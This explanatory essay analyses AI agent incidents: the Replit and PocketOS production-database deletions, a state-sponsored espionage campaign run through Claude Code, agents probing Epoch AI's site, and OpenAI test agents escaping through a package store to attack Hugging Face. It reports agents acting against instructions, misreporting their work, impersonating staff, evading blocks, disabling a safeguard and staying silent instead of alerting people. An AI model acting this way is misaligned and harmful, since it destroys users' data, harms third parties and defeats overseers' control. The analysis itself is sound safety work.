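An agent that stays inside its developer's systems does not need an income, because the developer already pays for the chips. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether the agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a "rogue deployment", which METR defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The four companies cooperated with the assessment, which covered whether the agents could take harmful actions, whether they might attempt them, and whether the attempts could succeed despite the companies' safeguards.

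METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, repeats the conclusion and calls such a deployment "minimal". METR was judging what could have happened and did not claim that any company had a rogue deployment. A small one would probably cost a large developer too little to stand out in its accounts.

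The companies gave METR their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information, so METR had better access than most outsiders have had. The companies also had some influence over the result, since each could redact details and could withdraw without public notice before approving the release of its information. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It says its conclusions stand despite these limits.

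The conclusion applies to agents in use between 16 February and 16 March 2026, and developers have since deployed stronger ones. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

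## Coding agents that deleted production databases

Limiting the number of copies of an agent does not protect against serious damage that a single agent can do. In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want, deleted a database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. In April 2026 another coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Both were production databases, meaning that they served live systems. Neither user had asked for a deletion, and no attacker was involved.

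### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, was testing whether he could build an application mainly by chatting with Replit's agent. He had begun blogging about the trial by 12 July, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025). Tom's Hardware reports that he complained of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data", but at the end of the eighth day he still liked the agent's writing and its responses to his ideas.

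Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", when the agent was supposed to change nothing. The agent also had instructions to show all proposed changes before making them, SFist (2025) reports. On the ninth day he discovered that it had deleted the live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The freeze evidently didn't remove the agent's ability to change live data, so it depended on the model following instructions.

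In Lemkin's screenshots, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment". These statements are poor evidence of what went wrong inside the model, because a language model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible explanation that may have little to do with the actual cause.

The agent then made a second, clearer mistake by telling Lemkin that he could not recover the data. According to The Stack, he seemed to believe this, although Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that returned an app to an earlier checkpoint and reversed database changes. The software writer Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin later tried the rollback anyway and got his data back. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that the agent had fabricated test results and data. Lemkin saw all this as an attempted cover-up. Whether or not it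 was one, a user who trusted the agent's report could have lost the data permanently by not trying the rollback.

Lemkin noticed the deletion within about a day, judging by a post of 18 July quoted in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones and to make rollback safer. According to Replit's current documentation, rolling back to a checkpoint restores the code and the test database but not the live one, which users can restore separately to an earlier point in time.

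### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on 25 April 2026, the day after the deletion. According to his account, the agent was Cursor, a popular coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it found a login detail that did not match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

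To do this, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete live data. The agent sent one command through Railway's API, the interface that programs use to control the service, and Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds.

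According to its written explanation, the agent mistakenly believed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It had not checked whether the live system used the same volume. Futurism warns that Crane's account isn't wholly reliable because it relies heavily on the AI's own diagnosis. But Railway employee Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the main facts that don't depend on that diagnosis: the agent found the token on the user's machine, the token gave access to the whole account, and the command took effect at once.

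Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes, much less time than Knight Capital's engineers took to stop their router, but the deletion was already complete. Railway stored the ordinary backups in the same volume as the data, so they seemed to have been deleted too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. Euronews (2026) put the outage at more than 30 hours, and at that point Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

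Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and Crane announced on the Sunday that he had his data back. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the restoration took 30 minutes once Cooper and Crane were in touch. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* describes it as apparently complete. PocketOS was therefore without the data for only about two days, though it is widely said to have lost three months' worth.

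Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane complained that customers could not restrict what a token could do, whereas Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but that Railway had not made it obvious which one to choose. ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* notes that some people on social media blamed Crane himself. Railway has since changed its API to delay deletions by 48 hours, and it now delays the deletion of backups as well.

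| | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Help build an application, but change nothing during a freeze | Routine work in a test environment |
| Mistake | Deleted live data, then reported that recovery was impossible | Assumed that the deletion would affect only the test environment |
| What made it possible | Ability to change the live database | A token with power over the whole hosting account |
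| Time until someone noticed | About a day or less | Ten minutes or less |
| Recovery | The user rolled the database back | The host restored an off-site backup about two days later |

### Failing at the task and succeeding at the deletion

In these two cases the agent's mistake was itself an effective action, although sceptics count unreliability as a limit on what agents can do. The PocketOS agent failed at its job, and in failing it deleted the database.

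The agent handled the individual steps competently. It found a working token, identified the command that deletes a volume and sent it correctly. A weaker agent might have got stuck at the failed login and done no harm, and a more careful one would have checked what the volume contained or asked Crane. If models' skill at carrying out commands improves faster than their judgment about when to do so, accidents like this could become more common as agents become more useful.

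Compounding errors are unlikely to stop an agent from deleting a database, because the deletion takes so few steps. If it needed five steps and the agent had a 95% chance of getting each one right, the agent would complete all five 77% of the time.

Scale played no part in either accident. Each took only one agent, and at the $10 an hour used in the previous section, nine seconds of an agent's time cost less than three cents. Speed mattered less than the headlines suggested. A slower agent would have destroyed the same data with the same command, although someone might have noticed it searching for a token. Reach mattered most. PocketOS never gave the agent the token for this purpose, but in practice the agent could reach anything it could unlock with a password or token it found in a file.

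### The careless administrator

Sceptics reply that a careless administrator can also delete a database with one command, and that people mistook live systems for test systems long before AI agents existed. Organisations already keep backups in a separate place, give each account only the permissions it needs, delay deletions and ask for confirmation. These measures limit the damage whether a person or an agent makes the mistake.

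PocketOS is good evidence for this view. A token restricted to web domains could not have deleted anything, and a 48-hour delay would have let Crane cancel the deletion. The off-site backup eventually restored the data, and Lemkin recovered his database with an existing feature, so the damage in both cases was limited.

But Railway offered one of these protections, a 48-hour window to undo deleting a volume, only on its website, where people were most likely to need it. Programs that deleted volumes through the API did not get it. Railway's staff knew about the difference. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS accident, an employee told another customer that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Either a person or a program may have sent the command to delete that volume. Railway later restored PocketOS's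 data, after Crane's complaint had spread widely, so a customer's chance of recovery may depend partly on how hard the host tries.

Having to type "DELETE" to confirm an action makes a person pause, but an agent can type it as easily as any other word. Crane therefore wants hosts to require approval that an agent cannot supply, such as a reply to a text message. He also cites a Cursor agent that acknowledged a user's instruction, "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and then ran more commands. Crane says a Cursor employee admitted in December 2025 that there was a critical bug in the mode meant to make agents wait for the user's approval. Approval by a person is safer, but it may become a formality if agents ask for it constantly. Similarly, in the study of 802 developers, human code reviewers approved more and more changes without comment.

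#### Would a person have paused?

Abdelwahab writes that a person who realises they have made a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. He offers no measurements, and Railway has an interest in blaming the agent. People also sometimes hide their mistakes, as Leeson did at Barings.

His argument is more convincing about the steps before the deletion. An employee who could not log in to a test system would most likely ask a colleague for the right password. Few would search unrelated files for a more powerful one, and fewer still would use it to delete storage they had not checked. Wrongly believing that a command will affect only the test system is a more ordinary human error, but a person probably wouldn't have got far enough to make it.

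#### How often agents get the chance

The number of opportunities to delete a database may matter more than the difference in carefulness between agents and people. Companies usually give administrative access to a few experienced people. An agent can often use whatever access it finds on the computer where it runs, and its user may have little experience. Abdelwahab writes that many customers now use Railway through agents, and that their level of experience varies far more than the platform's designers expected.

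Even if agents are no more careless than people, safeguards that were good enough for a few administrators may need to become much better, because agents can carry out far more operations. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's administrators carry out 200 risky operations a month and accidentally destroy data in one of every 5,000, or about once every two years. If agents raise the number to 10,000 a month and are just as careful, the company has two accidents a month. If backups fail to restore everything in one accident out of 20, permanent losses go from one in about 40 years to one every ten months.

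Nobody seems to have published the rates at which people and agents with the same access delete production data. The APEX-Agents trial counted unrequested file deletions, but it had no human comparison and did not involve live systems. Herb Sutter, a well-known C++ programmer, wrote in *Poll*, his 2026 introduction to a survey on the subject, that he regularly hears from companies whose agents deleted live data or acted after being explicitly told not to. Such reports show that the problem recurs but not how often, because nobody posts about the thousands of sessions in which an agent deleted nothing.

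Accidents have continued with newer models. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one and destroyed a database, according to the Russian-language report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). This time the backups saved only part of the data. In September *I broke something* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described, based on a Reddit post, a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If the post is accurate, speed mattered more than it did at PocketOS, because someone who stopped the deletion after ten seconds could have saved about nine-tenths of the files. However, a delete command run by a person can be just as fast.

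The remedies sceptics propose help only people who have them. In the forum post *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, Railway customer denseflux reported asking an agent to install a new tool beside a live application. The agent connected the tool to the live database instead of the new one and overwrote the data. Nobody has verified the story, but it describes an ordinary kind of mistake. The customer's cheap plan did not include backups, Railway's support bot declined to restore anything, and the customer expected to spend many hours, perhaps days, re-entering the data.

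## The 2025 espionage campaign and the October 2026 probing of Epoch AI

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed only one command. In two other cases, agents sent thousands of requests and achieved little. In 2025 spies used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. In October 2026 agents in a safety test probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and obtained no private data. Whether these results are reassuring depends on why the agents achieved so little.

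### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed in November. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

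The attackers built a framework in which Claude divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to sub-agents. It kept a record of progress, so an attack could continue over several days without anyone reconstructing what had happened. Most of the tools were standard open-source programs that security testers use. The attackers' own code mainly connected these tools to Claude.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work by itself. The human operators chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from scouting to a break-in, using stolen passwords to go further into a network, and deciding which data to take. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic says humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. If each target counts as one campaign, completing all 30 attempts would have taken only 120–180 such decisions.

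Anthropic also gives timings for two typical tasks. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the break-in. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes on review. At the midpoints of these ranges, the person worked for about one minute for every 20 to 25 minutes of Claude's time. One operator could therefore, in principle, have kept about 20 attacks going at once. A spy agency without AI agents would need many more skilled people to do the same, and any of them might refuse or leak.

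The operators got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for legitimate security companies that were testing defences, and by giving it jobs that looked harmless in isolation. Claude Code refused to take part in the penetration-testing trial described earlier but joined in these real break-ins, so its refusals seem to depend on how people present the job.

The campaign shows what agents can do for people who direct them. Claude was following its operators' instructions, so the campaign isn't evidence that agents disobey.

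Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. If that means four or five, the attackers got into roughly one target in seven. At one technology company, Claude searched internal systems, extracted data and sorted it by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic believes the group later handed its continuing access to other teams. The break-ins were presumably serious for the victims. We can't say whether one in seven is a poor result without knowing how often human spies succeed against similar targets.

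According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data, so the attackers had to check everything it reported. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. A bad password is easy to catch by trying it, but deciding whether a stolen document is secret or valuable may require someone who knows the subject.

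### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Nearly everything in this account comes from Anthropic, and outsiders have little to check it against. The company names no victims and publishes no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other investigators could use to confirm the attacks or look for them on their own systems. It says it has high confidence in the attribution to China but does not present the evidence.

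Anthropic's interests are mixed. It sells AI models, and it ends its report by urging security teams to use AI for defence. But it also had to admit that spies had used its product successfully, and it volunteered that the product was unreliable.

Anthropic inferred the 80–90% figure from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity, and it could see only what passed through Claude. If the operators did some of the work with other tools or models, their true share was larger. The figure also doesn't show whose contribution mattered most, since a few orders can direct a great deal of work.

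The timings are also hard to reconcile with the fabrications, because two to ten minutes is not long to carefully check several hours of findings from an agent that often exaggerates. The operators may have done more checking that Anthropic couldn't see, or they may have checked too little and wasted time on false leads.

Anthropic's announcement originally gave the peak speed as "thousands of requests per second". The next day the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often multiple per second. At three a second, 5,000 requests take about 28 minutes, compared with a few seconds at the rate first reported. As Anthropic emphasises, the corrected rate is still far faster than a person can type commands, but it is unremarkable for software. Knight Capital's router made about 1,500 trades a second in 2012. Anthropic's total also combined several instances of Claude working on several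 targets at once.

This campaign is weak evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that less experienced groups with fewer resources may now be able to carry out attacks on this scale. The conclusion could still be right, but the group behind this campaign was, by Anthropic's description, well-resourced and professional, and had built a custom framework.

The penetration-testing trial independently supports the general claim that agents could do most of the technical work, so the doubts apply mostly to the exact percentages and the attackers' identity.

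Anthropic also does not say when the campaign began. After detecting it, the company spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. It could intervene because the attackers were using its model on its servers. If they had run a model on their own machines, Anthropic would have had no accounts to ban.

### An impossible task

In the second case, Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, wanted to know whether agents would do unauthorised things when given an impossible task, even with the model's built-in safeguards switched on. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, the researchers asked the agents for the official answers to problems that did not exist in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics. The researchers repeatedly told the agents never to stop or give up, but did not tell them to break into a website or pretend to be anyone else.

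On 20 October about 40 agents began to search Epoch AI's live website for administrators' passwords and private records of FrontierMath evaluations. Epoch AI had not agreed to take part. It set up a "hotline" that let the agents write to its staff. In three hours the agents sent 487 messages and made 36,411 requests to a planted endpoint, an address that appeared to give programs access to data. In some messages the agents used the names of real Epoch AI employees, and in others they claimed to be engineers or auditors who needed the benchmark data. A later investigation also found more than 200 attempts to reach the evaluation records.

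Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* lists three such events in October and states that nobody accessed private data. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI did not independently verify the identification. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* says Google had released the model a week earlier. The requests and messages are better established than the model's identity because they reached Epoch AI's own systems.

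#### Who noticed first

Press accounts seem to disagree about who discovered the probing. The French edition of Tom's Hardware says the unusual activity alerted Epoch AI, but also that Epoch AI learned of it the following day. TecnoAndroid says Epoch AI noticed the activity, but also that Trajectory Labs discovered everything by reading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch AI the next morning.

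These accounts are consistent if Epoch AI saw the traffic on 20 October and learned on the 21st whose agents had caused it. The hotline supports this reading, since Epoch AI is unlikely to have opened a line for agents unless it suspected they were involved. Epoch AI therefore probably noticed the probing before the company running the agents did. It is unclear how long the probing had gone on by then.

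The number of agents is also slightly uncertain. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* mentions 80, while the other accounts give about 40 for the first day. Both figures could be right if 80 agents took part over the whole test.

#### Back to the live site

Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI agreed to continue with a local copy of the website. On 23 October some agents recognised that it was a copy and went back to the real site. Trajectory Labs blocked the addresses the agents had used, and one agent switched to another address. The researchers then blocked direct connections, and an agent retrieved public pages through an outside service. Epoch AI told the researchers about some of these repeat visits, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, based on a report by the news site BleepingComputer.

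| Stage | What the researchers allowed | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October | Internet access, without Epoch AI's consent | Probed the live site and impersonated staff |
| 23 October | A local copy of the site | Reached the live site again despite several blocks |
| From 26 October | Internet access, with Epoch AI's consent | Made over 65,000 more requests to the planted endpoint and impersonated staff again |
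| Final phase | No internet access, and a fake control that seemed to block the connection | Disabled the fake control in all three completed runs |

The last result shows that the agents would switch off something they took for a safeguard. It is less alarming than it sounds, because the control was a prop and, as AndreyEx points out, the agents did not break out of real isolation.

Trajectory Labs suspended all its misalignment tests on 2 November, 13 days after the first event. It admitted that it had tested agents on an organisation without the organisation's consent and had relied on the model's safeguards without enough monitoring of its own.

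The test is weak evidence of how often agents behave like this in ordinary work, because the researchers designed it to provoke the behaviour. Few users set an impossible task and forbid the agent to stop, but people do set impossible tasks by accident. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat in that case had usually been given an impossible task by accident.

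### Three hundred requests an hour

The volume on 20 October looks less extraordinary when we divide it by the number of agents:

*36,411 requests ÷ (40 agents × 3 hours) ≈ 303 requests per agent-hour*

That is one request per agent every 12 seconds, or every 24 seconds if there were 80 agents. A person could click on links that fast, at least for a while. All the agents together made 3.4 requests a second, and a simple script sending 100 a second would have matched their total in about six minutes.

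The volume of requests came mostly from the number of agents and their persistence. One person clicking every 12 seconds would need 120 hours, or three working weeks, to make as many, and would surely have given up long before finishing.

The agents' pace probably varied widely around this average. An agent can write a short program that sends hundreds of requests and then spend several minutes deciding what to try next, so the number of requests doesn't measure how many decisions it made. The messages may be a better guide to how fast the agents worked at tasks that need some thought. Each agent sent about four an hour, a rate an office worker could easily match.

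Even unsuccessful messages take up the recipient's time. An employee who spent one minute on each of the 487 messages in the three-hour burst would have needed a full working day. Epoch AI invited the messages, but an organisation that received them in its ordinary inbox would have to sort them from genuine ones.

### Why so little came of it

The agents could not have completed the original task on the live site because the answers did not exist. Their requests to the planted endpoint are also nearly useless as a test of their ability, because the address presumably led nowhere and even a skilled intruder would have got nothing from it. The absence of any success in 36,411 requests would suggest a success rate below about one in 12,000 only if each request had been an independent try at a real weakness.

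The attempts to reach the evaluation records are more informative because those records are real. If 200 independent attempts all failed, the success rate per attempt could still be as high as about 1.5%. At a rate of 1%, all 200 would fail about 13% of the time. The agents probably repeated similar attempts, so their failures are even weaker evidence that the site's defences work than 200 independent failures would be.

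There is also some evidence that the defences mattered. The agents had turned a shared store of software packages into a message board for exchanging information about weaknesses. In one run, an agent posted a way past the restrictions on a copy of Epoch AI's site that the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable. Another agent used it to obtain login details and complete the task. So at least some of the agents could exploit a weakness when one existed, and could benefit from each other's discoveries. This was a single success, however, and the press did not report how many other agents failed on the same copy.

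Poor judgment also played a part. The agents posed as Epoch AI employees in messages to a hotline meant for agents, which Epoch AI's own employees were reading. They sent tens of thousands of requests to one address, when a careful intruder would have tried to stay unnoticed. A sensible person would also have started to suspect that the problems did not exist. The agents' instructions forbade stopping, which explains some of this behavior, but did not require them to be conspicuous.

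GTG-1002 had real secrets to find, so its failures need a different explanation. Strong defences probably stopped some attempts, and Claude's false reports may have spoiled others. Anthropic's bans may also have ended some attacks that would have succeeded with more time. Anthropic does not explain how the attempts failed, so we can't tell which of these causes mattered most.

Sceptics can fairly cite both cases as evidence that agents' actions often achieve nothing, which lowers the share that take effect in the accounting formula. How far that protects other organisations depends on why the actions failed. If the target had good defences, the next target may lack them and be more like the vulnerable copy. If the agents showed poor judgment, that is a limit of current models that developers are trying to remove. If there was nothing to find, that doesn't protect an organisation that has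 secrets.

The share of actions that took effect also varied greatly with the agents' goal. Tens of thousands of requests produced no private data. Yet on 23 October a few actions got around each of Trajectory Labs' blocks, and the agents disabled the fake control in every completed run. They were much better at escaping their own operator's restrictions than at breaking into someone else's website. Operators rely on the same kind of restrictions to stop agents that go astray.

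## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Agents at OpenAI got past their own operator's restrictions and then broke into Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, they ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers and copied private data, which nobody had asked them to do.

Most of the facts come from two reports published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical account. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), in which Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reconstructed what the agents did and wrote. The three took no payment from OpenAI, but they used its models for free and let it redact confidential details. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so neither report verifies the other.

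### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. Each task names a program and a weakness, and the agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The test's creators estimate that in 30–40% of tasks the weakness cannot lead to the data, so the agent has no honest way to succeed. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

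On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on this test, some with enough budget to run for days. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet. But they all fetched software from the same package store, a program called Artifactory, and some noticed they could leave each other notes there. At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help, which started the main message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack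 on Hugging Face. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first request for help in the package store |
| 26 May | Agents use the store to reach the internet |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator control of the store, and an alert leads staff to the test |
| 4–7 July | The store breaks down, OpenAI rebuilds it, and testing resumes |
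| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up new message boards |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' access credentials exposed online |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server hands over confidential data |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop at the same time |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the agents that remain |
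| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI receives an alert, stops the test and links it to the attack |

### Speed

After running their first command on one server, the agents took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of computers managed together). They had spent longer preparing, since an agent had found the first working credentials about 30 hours before that command, and the main message board was then nearly three days old. Neither report compares the agents with a human team, so we don't know how long skilled human intruders would have taken.

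Each agent acted at a modest pace. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counts more than 17,000 events in the log of the attackers' actions, or about 24 for each of the 700 agents. Even if all the events fell within 48 hours, the agents together produced only about six a minute. The agents that probed Epoch AI's website made about 200 requests a minute, and Knight Capital's router traded far faster than that. The log may be incomplete, but one or two missing events per agent would not change the comparison.

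The agents shared discoveries much faster than people usually do. They first obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, and the server's credentials were on their message board 26 minutes later. Other agents reproduced the method without having to search for it themselves. About 20% of the agents on the board had taken part in the attack before that discovery, and within hours the share exceeded 90%. A human group would have had to wake people up, brief them and persuade them to drop their other work. Most of the attack also took place over a weekend, which doesn't matter to agents but may have affected the defenders.

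### Scale and coordination

The agent that started the message board soon met another agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The first agent handed over its notes, and the second became the most active coordinator of the first days. In its written reasoning, the coordinator planned to delegate the work. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to the coordinator.

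Even so, the first coordinator never ran the whole operation. It sent about a fifth of all assignments at first and about a twentieth by 11 July. Other agents coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face, so stopping the first coordinator would probably not have prevented the attack.

The agents developed rules for sharing the work. An agent could "own" a shared resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. Some set up personal mailboxes when the main board became too crowded. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name on 13 July, at least 19 began signing messages with cryptographic keys so that others could check who sent them.

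The rules sometimes worked. One agent had access to a stranger's e-mail account and asked the board whether it should write to a researcher to request private data. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. In another case, an agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

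#### Copies that did not refuse

The Barings case doesn't show how often copies of a model would refuse to join a harmful scheme, or whether they would report one another. When the attack on Hugging Face began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours. Over 90% of them joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly.

Most of the agents seem to have joined without being ordered to. Wijk and colleagues used software to label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as looking for information about how OpenAI would score the test, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as helping other agents. An agent could have more than one label, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully.

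Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. These doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out. Another had a credential that could restart or delete Hugging Face's servers. It decided not to do either, but it kept exploring. One agent that carried on said it did so because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

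The investigators also searched all the roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person. They found between three and six, but none of these agents alerted anyone. If each of the 700 attackers had independently had even a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none would do so would have been about one in 1,100. In the fraud data, by contrast, tips exposed 43% of the schemes.

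The agents were more likely to stay silent because they were so similar. Nearly all ran on one model, which OpenAI had trained to work with other agents. They also had no obvious way to contact a person, though none looked for one. Some reported problems to the message board instead. A company could give agents a channel for reporting each other and measure whether they use it. Without one, the 700 agents offered little more protection than one agent would have, though any of them could have spoken up.

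#### What the group could do that one agent could not

The calculation for repeated attempts, given earlier with METR's data, treated each agent as working alone. In this attack the agents learned from each other, which made the group more capable than the same agents working separately. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of the same ability probably would not have reached, even with much more time.

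Some of that progress came from agents that ran experiments to learn how the scoring worked, even though doing so might crash their session or make them fail the test. Coordinators appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents with little budget left. In *Ajeya Cotra*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview about the investigation, host Dwarkesh Patel called this perhaps the scariest part of the episode.

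He also mentioned a dispute about whether these were real sacrifices. Many volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing an answer they should not have seen, so they had almost nothing to lose by volunteering, and one of them gave exactly this reason. The agent that had first proposed one kind of experiment backed out when its turn came, after estimating that the risk was too high. The transcripts therefore fit a fairly ordinary weighing of what each agent stood to lose, together with some willingness to help others. The distinction hardly matters to anyone defending a network, because the group got its experiments either way.

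### Reach

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the programs that process datasets on its live service. They gained full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied a private 731-megabyte file of test material and collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging system. They modified one of the private repositories and proposed the change, but it never reached the live product.

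They took over a customer's program on Modal, a cloud computing service, and worked from there. They also stored files in a user's account at a company that OpenAI does not name. OpenAI found no sign that they had compromised either provider's own systems.

The PocketOS agent used a single token, whereas in this attack each credential could lead to further systems, where the agents found more credentials. The permissions OpenAI had granted gave the agents access to almost nothing outside the test, so a list of those permissions would have been a poor guide to what the agents could affect.

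The agents also reached OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents in later runs read 956 passwords, keys and similar secrets from an internal store, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says none of this activity affected customer data. Still, agents with credentials for a monitoring tool may be able to interfere with the people trying to stop them, which would increase the time needed to halt them.

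One of those later runs used a different internal model. Its agents found material earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the package store. The formula in the first section counts harm only until someone stops the agents, but in this case some of the earlier agents' work remained useful to other agents after the earlier ones had stopped.

### Time to halt

The agents launched in July first reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July. OpenAI received the alert that led it to stop them at 12:03 on 19 July, eleven and a half days later. Staff began to shut down the test about five and a half hours after that. They deployed most of the containment measures from 20 July, when they also realised that their agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The answer changes a good deal with the choice of starting point:

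| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's server gives up data, 11 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out, 13 July | About 2 days |
| July's agents first reach the internet, 8 July | OpenAI receives the alert, 19 July | 11.5 days |
| Agents control the package store, 26 June | OpenAI begins to stop the test, 19 July | 23 days |
| Agents first reach the internet through the store, 26 May | OpenAI begins to stop the test, 19 July | 54 days |

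The last two rows cover several groups of agents in different runs, so they measure how long OpenAI took to deal with a recurring problem. For the agents that attacked Hugging Face, the fairest figure is eleven and a half days, much shorter than the year it takes to discover a typical employee fraud. But the agents did their damage at Hugging Face in the first six days, so for most of the time that OpenAI was unaware, it could have prevented little further damage there.

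#### The warnings

OpenAI had several chances to act earlier. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store to communicate and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

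The store broke down on 4 July under the volume of agent activity. The next day staff discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, removed the credentials the agents had used, and rebuilt it. Cyber testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that a message board existed or why it mattered.

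This resembles Knight Capital's 97 unread e-mails, except that OpenAI's staff read the warnings. In June they let the run continue, and in July they repaired the store and resumed testing. The repairs would have been a reasonable response to an ordinary software bug, but they worked badly here because the agents still had a reason to look for a way out after staff closed one route, and they kept looking.

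Hugging Face noticed the attack first, through a monitoring system that uses language models to sort through security data. The company had shut the agents out three days before it announced the attack. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attackers had taken any of OpenAI's data.

OpenAI now uses software to read its agents' reasoning and says the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI tested the software on an incident it already understood, and an alert helps only if someone stops the run.

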